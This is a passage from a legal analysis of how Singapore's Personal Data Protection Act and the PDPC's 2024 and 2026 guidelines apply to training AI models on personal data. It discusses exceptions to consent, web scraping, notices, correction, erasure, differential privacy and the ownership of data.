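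Neither view binds Singapore, but the PDPA's definition raises the same question. If a model will produce a patient's name and diagnosis when prompted, that information seems to be personal data held by whoever has the model. Giving the model to another hospital might then be a disclosure, even if the first hospital never shared the scans.

Allen and colleagues could reply that the risk they identified was misuse, and that extracting a patient's details from a model is a form of misuse. A developer that relied on legitimate interests would have to guard against it. The hospitals could remove names, delete duplicate records, which models memorise more readily, and try to extract data from the model before letting anyone use it.

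This is a good reply for the legitimate interests exception, which makes the developer look for this kind of harm before training starts. It does not defend the broader claim that developers need no specific permission to train, and it would protect people under a new exemption only if Parliament wrote the same duty into it. The business improvement exception has no such duty, although organisations must still protect the data they hold. Memorisation is therefore another reason to prefer legitimate interests, though the four did not emphasise it. They liked that exception mainly because it lets organisations work together.

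A second difficulty is that a developer usually trains a model in order to use it. The shop's guess about diabetes does no harm while it stays on a test server, and the four would say that the law should apply when the shop acts on it. That is reasonable if the law on deployment is strong enough. But in the same response they pointed out that the PDPA contains no general duty to make AI systems fair or to keep a human in charge of them, although they would support one. Until such a duty exists, the rules on training are one of the few parts of the Act that regulators can use to stop a bad project early.

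### An exemption modelled on copyright

Allen and colleagues took their model from the Copyright Act 2021. Section 244 lets someone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational data analysis, which includes training AI, without the owner's permission. The older fair use rule might already have allowed this, but Parliament preferred an express exception. Allen and colleagues concluded from this that developers need certainty, and added that a clear rule could attract AI companies to Singapore.

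This is a good model for drafting because a hospital's lawyer can apply a list of conditions more easily than a general standard, and Parliament can debate the trade-off openly instead of leaving it to a regulator's guidance.

The comparison is weaker on what the two laws protect. A novelist usually chose to publish her novel, and money can make up for much of the loss if copying reduces sales, whereas a patient did not publish her scan, and money cannot undo the disclosure of her diagnosis. Copyright law can also treat training as harmless when nobody reads the copy and the model does not compete with the book. But a model trained on personal data can affect someone because it has learned about people like her. A developer can also often remove a person's identity from a record and still learn from it, but cannot train on a novel without using its text. An exemption for personal data therefore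 ought to be narrower than the one for copyright. It could apply only where anonymised data would not do, and require the developer to test for memorisation and delete the training copy afterwards.

Tan and Lee recommended smaller changes. They wanted more illustrations in the copyright exception and no change to the PDPA's research exception.

### What the PDPC adopted in March 2024

The PDPC received seven responses and issued its final guidelines, which are not legally binding, on 1 March 2024. It kept the division between development and deployment that the four had praised, and confirmed that organisations may consider either the business improvement exception or the research exception for training AI.

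The PDPC reads the business improvement conditions generously. In deciding whether it needs personal data, a company may consider cost, the quality of the resulting system and common industry practice. If personal data is a small part of a large dataset and would take disproportionate effort to anonymise, that may justify leaving it in. Cost is a sensible factor, but industry practice is risky, because companies that all use identifiable data out of habit can justify it by pointing to each other. The guidelines partly offset this risk by encouraging companies to use as little personal data as possible and to have senior managers approve and record the choice not to anonymise.

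They also say that attackers may be able to recover information about the training data from a finished model, and that organisations should assess this risk and reduce it where possible. This risk weakens the idea that development raises no privacy issue of its own, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that the danger is misuse.

The PDPC added guidance on legitimate interests after a request for clarification, but put it in the part on deployment. Its example is feeding personal data into a system that detects or prevents illegal activity, and its reply to the consultation also mentioned fraud detection. The PDPC did not say in either document whether legitimate interests can support training, which was what the four who requested clarification had asked. The wording of the Act does not rule it out.

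The final guidelines also do not explain how section 11 applies to training, as the four had requested, and they keep the passage on innovation and quality of life that the four had found too broad. The four had objected that the draft's examples of development were really examples of deployment, but the final list still consists of examples such as recommendation engines and software that assigns jobs to platform workers. Data Protection Report's *Singapore releases new guidelines on the use of personal data in AI* (2024) noted that the guidelines do not discuss generative AI, so the question about language models was left unanswered. In July 2026 the PDPC told developers of generative AI to consider deemed consent or an exception, such as business improvement or research, before turning to consent, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

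The PDPC did not respond to the proposed exemption in March 2024. After some respondents complained that it had overlooked their comments, it issued its *Addendum to Response to Feedback on Public Consultation on Proposed Advisory Guidelines* (2024) a month later. The addendum dealt with synthetic data, rule-based systems and the use of personal data to correct bias, but again did not mention an exemption for training. This silence is not quite a rejection, because the consultation was about guidelines, as the four had recognised when they made the proposal, and only Parliament can amend the Act.

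## Notice, correction and other protections when consent is not asked

A company that trains a model under the business improvement or research exception does not have to get consent from the people whose data it uses, or even tell them. Those people depend on other protections, such as a way to correct mistakes or a duty on companies to use the finished system fairly.

### Notices and fairness once a system is in use

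In their 2023 submission, Allen and colleagues supported the PDPC's draft guidance on telling people how an AI system uses their data. But they warned that if the PDPC applied the duty to notify too strictly, users would get so many notices that they would stop paying attention to them. The warning is sound, but it is mainly about the number of notices, and someone refused a loan would probably read a one-sentence notice in the refusal letter.

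Their other point on deployment was about accountability. The PDPC's draft suggested that companies' written policies could describe how they made automated decisions fair and, where the effect on a person was greater, how humans oversaw them. The four favoured a general duty of fairness, transparency and human oversight but could not find one in the PDPA. They worried that the draft would lead companies to think the PDPA already contained this duty, and they asked the PDPC to change the wording.

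Suppose a lender's model learns to reject people who shop at discount stores. The lender may have valid consent, keep the data secure and use it to assess credit, a purpose any reasonable person would accept. Section 23 requires the lender to make a reasonable effort to ensure that data is accurate if it is likely to use the data for a decision about someone, but these shopping records are accurate. The unfairness comes from what the model infers from them, and the Act has no rule aimed at such inferences.

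Chik, in *Artificial Intelligence & data protection in Singapore*, a podcast for SMU, said that AI should be fair and non-discriminatory, and that the public must understand what organisations use it for and, in some cases, that they are using it at all. The government has since addressed public understanding with a voluntary scheme for chatbots. Companies that join publish a plain-language card stating what the chatbot is for, what it is not for and how it may handle data. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech By Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Data Festival*, compared the card with the label on a packet of medicine. Koek and Curatella reported that Denise Wong, the Data Protection Commissioner, told a panel at the same festival that Singapore combines binding law with guidance it can update quickly. That is a reasonable way to keep up with chatbots, but the rejected borrower cannot enforce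 the card because the scheme is voluntary.

### Scraping the web

The PDPC published its guidelines on generative AI on 20 July 2026, after a month-long consultation to which 40 organisations responded, according to Xinhua's *Singapore requires consent for reuse of user data in GenAI development* (2026). The guidelines are advisory, but they explain how the PDPC interprets binding duties.

Much of the data for these models comes from scraping, in which software copies web pages in bulk. According to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026), the PDPA's publicly available exception lets a developer scrape personal data that anyone can see online without restriction, and train on it without consent.

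Accounts of the guidelines conflict on data behind a "digital barrier", such as a paywall, a registration page or a tool that blocks automated visitors. GDPRLocal's *Singapore AI Training Data Guidelines* (2026), a vendor's blog post, says the exception applies only where there was no barrier. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's PDPC issues new advisory guidance on use of personal data* (2026) says data behind a barrier can still count as publicly available, and the developer has to assess each case. Stephenson Harwood's account is more convincing, because Rahmat Lim & Partners note that the PDPC gives examples of data it considers public despite a barrier.

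The developer should consider what the barrier is for, whom it keeps out, how many steps it takes to get past it and whether the same data is freely available elsewhere. If a running club puts its members' race times behind a free registration form that anyone can complete in a minute, those times may well be publicly available. If the committee has to approve each visitor, they probably aren't, unless the race organiser has published the same results openly.

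A developer that wants to rely on the exception when it is reasonably arguable that the data is not public must record its reasoning and produce the record if the PDPC asks. This resembles the written assessment for legitimate interests and has the same weakness, since the company that wants the data makes the assessment. The PDPC's June draft proposed, as a best practice, that developers tell a website's owner before scraping behind its barrier, according to Rajah & Tann's *PDPC Proposes New Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data*. ASIFMA, a trade association for banks and asset managers, wrote in its *Response to Public Consultation* (2026) that the owner would then assess whether the data was public, and asked whether a developer could go ahead if the owner never replied. Neither Rahmat Lim & Partners nor Rajah & Tann's *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative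 AI Development* (2026) mentions this step in summarising the final guidelines.

The PDPC advises people who put personal data online to set up a suitable barrier if they do not want developers to scrape it. A website's owner can do that, but a runner whose name and time the club posted cannot, and neither can a passer-by whom someone films with smart glasses. According to Koek and Curatella, speakers at another festival event said that the exception may leave such bystanders with little recourse. They also noted that the PDPA has no special category for sensitive data such as biometrics, so protection has to come from broader requirements such as reasonableness.

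That makes the open-ended test Chik defended in 2022 especially important. A developer may train on public data only if a reasonable person would consider the use appropriate. Even ASIFMA, whose members have many lawyers, was unsure how to apply that standard and asked the PDPC for benchmarks. Until the PDPC or a court decides some scraping cases, neither the developer nor the runner can be sure what the test permits.

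### Training on customers' data

A different part of the guidelines covers customers' data, which includes what people give a company and what they generate by using its services. According to Baker McKenzie, a notice about "new product development" is too vague when the company relies on consent for large-scale training or fine-tuning, meaning work that develops or changes the model's parameters or underlying capabilities. The notice must let people understand which types of data the company will use, how it will train on them and what the model does. The PDPC also encourages companies to explain how people can refuse or withdraw consent.

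Teo gave the example of a customer service team that wants to use call recordings to improve a model. Callers are used to hearing that a company may record them for quality checks, but the recordings can include their addresses and billing details. She said the team should tell callers plainly about the training, and could do so by updating its privacy policy and the scripts that staff read when asking for consent.

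The script is the more useful of the two because the caller will hear it. The PDPC does not prescribe a format and accepts notices in privacy policies and terms of service, so a company could meet the rule with a precise sentence in a document that hardly anyone opens. ASIFMA had objected to separate notices partly because they would cause "notification fatigue", much as the four had warned in 2023. It added that, in its members' experience, customers who dislike AI uses of their data rarely distinguish between uses. If that is right, being able to refuse matters more to these customers than the detail in a notice.

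Two other rules protect that choice. The Act's limit on making a purchase conditional on consent also applies to training. Earlier consent does not cover training that departs so materially from the original purpose that a reasonable person would not consider it appropriate. ASIFMA had wanted companies to be able to keep using data collected under older, general notices, but the second rule, on fresh consent, leaves them little freedom to do so.

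But all of this applies only when the company needs consent. The business improvement and research exceptions still apply, and Baker McKenzie states that a company needs an AI-specific notice only where it relies on consent. Xinhua's headline that Singapore "requires consent" for reusing customers' data is therefore too broad, as is the report in the Malay-language newspaper Berita Harian, *Syarikat wajib maklum penggunaan data peribadi bagi latihan model AI* (2026), that organisations must tell users when they train on their data. The shop could fine-tune a shopping assistant on five years of purchases without telling its members, provided that anonymised records would not do and a reasonable person would find the use appropriate.

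The exemption that Allen and colleagues proposed might have let a company notify people without asking for their consent. Under the guidelines, a company that relies on express consent must both notify people and ask them, while one that qualifies for the business improvement exception does not have to do either. The closest existing route is the legitimate interests exception, which requires the company to make information about its use of the data available but does not let people opt out.

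The PDPC's reasons support the four on this point. Berita Harian reported that the PDPC thought specific notices necessary because models can reveal sensitive data, such as health and credit records, and because data is hard to delete or correct after training. Both problems are just as serious when a company trains under an exception. A notice that offers no choice is less useful to the person who receives it, and it adds to the number of notices people get. But it would still let customers leave or ask what the company holds about them, which they are unlikely to do if they don't know it is training a model.

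### Who answers for a finished system

Several companies may handle the same person's data once a model is in use. Suppose a clinic buys an appointment assistant from a software firm, which built it on a large developer's model. The PDPC calls the clinic the system deployer, the software firm the system provider and the developer the model provider.

The clinic is primarily responsible for ensuring that the assistant meets its obligations under the PDPA. The developer must comply with the whole Act when it trains its model, including when it collects patients' conversations from the assistant for further training. If it keeps identifiable training data for future models, the PDPC encourages it to publish a policy explaining why. The software firm has full duties for data it uses to build its own products. But when it only processes patients' data for the clinic, it is a "data intermediary"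 with far fewer duties, mainly to keep the data secure and not to hold it for too long.

Allen and colleagues raised this gap in 2023. They asked the PDPC to make clear that the customer should write into its contract the many good practices in the PDPC's earlier draft that would not bind an intermediary. A large bank can do that, but a clinic with two doctors will probably have to accept the software firm's standard terms.

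The PDPC now encourages providers to share information about their safeguards, such as test results and data breach procedures, and expects the deployer to get enough of it to judge the whole system. ASIFMA had asked for a minimum list of what providers should disclose. Such a list would have helped the clinic more than encouragement does, because the clinic is responsible for a system whose inner workings only its suppliers know.

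### Correcting a model

People can ask to see and correct their personal data even after a company has used it to develop a generative model. The company must agree unless an exception in the PDPA applies.

Correcting an entry in a database is fairly easy. Some AI systems look up documents in a separate store before they answer, and the PDPC gives correcting data in such a store as an example of a request that a company can reasonably grant. An error that the model has learned in training is much harder to remove, because no single entry contains it. The PDPC wants companies to check data when they collect it, record where it came from and remove errors from the training set before they train the next model. It also wants them to adopt methods for removing errors from the model itself as those methods mature. In the meantime, companies can use output filters, which block or change certain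 answers.

ASIFMA had asked the PDPC to treat a company as compliant if it acts reasonably, even if it cannot yet make the correction. The final guidelines come close to this in practice, though Stephenson Harwood stresses that technical difficulty does not remove the duty.

If the shop's model wrongly marks the woman as probably diabetic, the shop does not have to correct the guess, because the Act's Sixth Schedule exempts derived personal data from the duty to correct. She can still ask to see the guess, subject to other exceptions.

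### False stories about real people

In his 2024 article, Chik explains how generative AI works and why it threatens both privacy and accuracy. He examines current and expected law and policy, and proposes legal and non-legal measures to protect personal data and counter false narratives about people.

The combination makes sense because a generative model can invent facts as well as repeat them. Suppose a chatbot tells a parent that a named teacher lost her job for stealing. The model may have been trained only on accurate documents, none of which says this, and still have composed the claim word by word from patterns in their text. The claim is still personal data, like a wrong guess about diabetes. But the good practices for clean training data target errors that a model copies, and do much less about those it makes up.

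The teacher could ask the developer to correct the statement, but the developer might reply that it holds no such statement until somebody asks the question. She could also sue for defamation or seek an order under the Protection from Harassment Act 2014, which lets a court act against false statements of fact about a person. Either would be awkward because the chatbot may word the story differently for each user, and she may never see it. An output filter would work faster, but if the developer simply blocks her name, the chatbot also stops giving true information about her and anyone else with the same name.

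This is a good argument for Chik's decision to look beyond legal remedies. A developer could protect the teacher before she knows she needs protecting, by making its chatbot cite a source for any accusation or refuse to make one without a source. A court can usually act only after someone has repeated the story to her.

### Erasure and differential privacy

The PDPA has no general right of erasure. Neither the right to withdraw consent nor the limit on keeping old data lets people demand deletion whenever they wish. Such a right would be most valuable to people who were never asked for consent, because they have no consent to withdraw.

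Erasure would work better for the training set than for the model. A developer can delete a record in seconds, but may have to retrain the model to remove all trace of it, and approximate methods are hard to verify. Borkar and colleagues' findings on removing details from training data suggest that erasure could also expose other people.

Differential privacy works earlier, by adding random noise during training. In its basic form, it ensures that including or leaving out any one person's record changes the probability of any given result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and, usually, a less accurate model. Allen and colleagues argued that one record makes little difference to a large model, and this method would let the developer prove that rather than assume it. The loss of accuracy would be most harmful to projects like the three hospitals' search for a rare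 cancer, where the few positive cases are the most important training data.

### Software that looks for breaches

Chik also saw AI as a way to enforce data protection law. In April 2020 he told SMU City Perspectives that the public sector could use it to detect when organisations breach privacy under the PDPA. Companies would also use it to meet their obligations, which can be complex in a large organisation. He expected AI to feature in new rules on accountability and designing systems with privacy in mind.

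Software could help with the shortage of enforcement by comparing thousands of apps with their privacy policies and flagging those that send data to companies the policies don't mention. It would be less useful against improper training, which happens on a company's own servers. The PDPC would need access to those servers, and the PDPA does not cover the PDPC itself because it is a public agency.

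Chik wanted the authorities to decide how far such systems may run on their own, and when a person should step in to reverse a decision. The same article described a dispute over an automated cryptocurrency exchange, in which the judges had to consider what a programmer knew to decide whether a trade was a mistake. The Court of Appeal upheld the contract, though its judges did not all agree. A similar problem would arise if the PDPC's software wrongly accused a company, which would want an official who could examine the evidence and withdraw the accusation.

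### Owning personal data

Chik (2021) discusses the role of AI in data protection in the book chapter *The future of personal data protection law in Singapore*. The chapter also discusses the "propertisation" of personal data, which means treating it as something a person owns. The introduction to his podcast lists the usefulness of data ownership among the questions regulators still face.

One attraction of ownership is that the shop's members could charge for the use of their purchase records instead of giving them up for loyalty points. Parliament could also design the right so that owners can sue over an unauthorised use without proving the kind of direct loss that Martin Piper failed to prove.

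The main objection is that people may sign away their property as easily as they consent. A member who agrees to terms without reading them will sell her data the same way, and may end up worse off, because she can withdraw consent but normally can't undo a sale. She would probably also be paid little. If one record hardly affects a model, as the four argued, a developer has little reason to pay more than a few cents for it.

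Parliament could address this by banning outright sales and allowing only licences that the owner can cancel. That would protect people better, but a licence like that is very close to the consent the PDPA already provides, plus a payment. The ban would also not settle who owns the guess about diabetes, since it was partly based on strangers' purchases.
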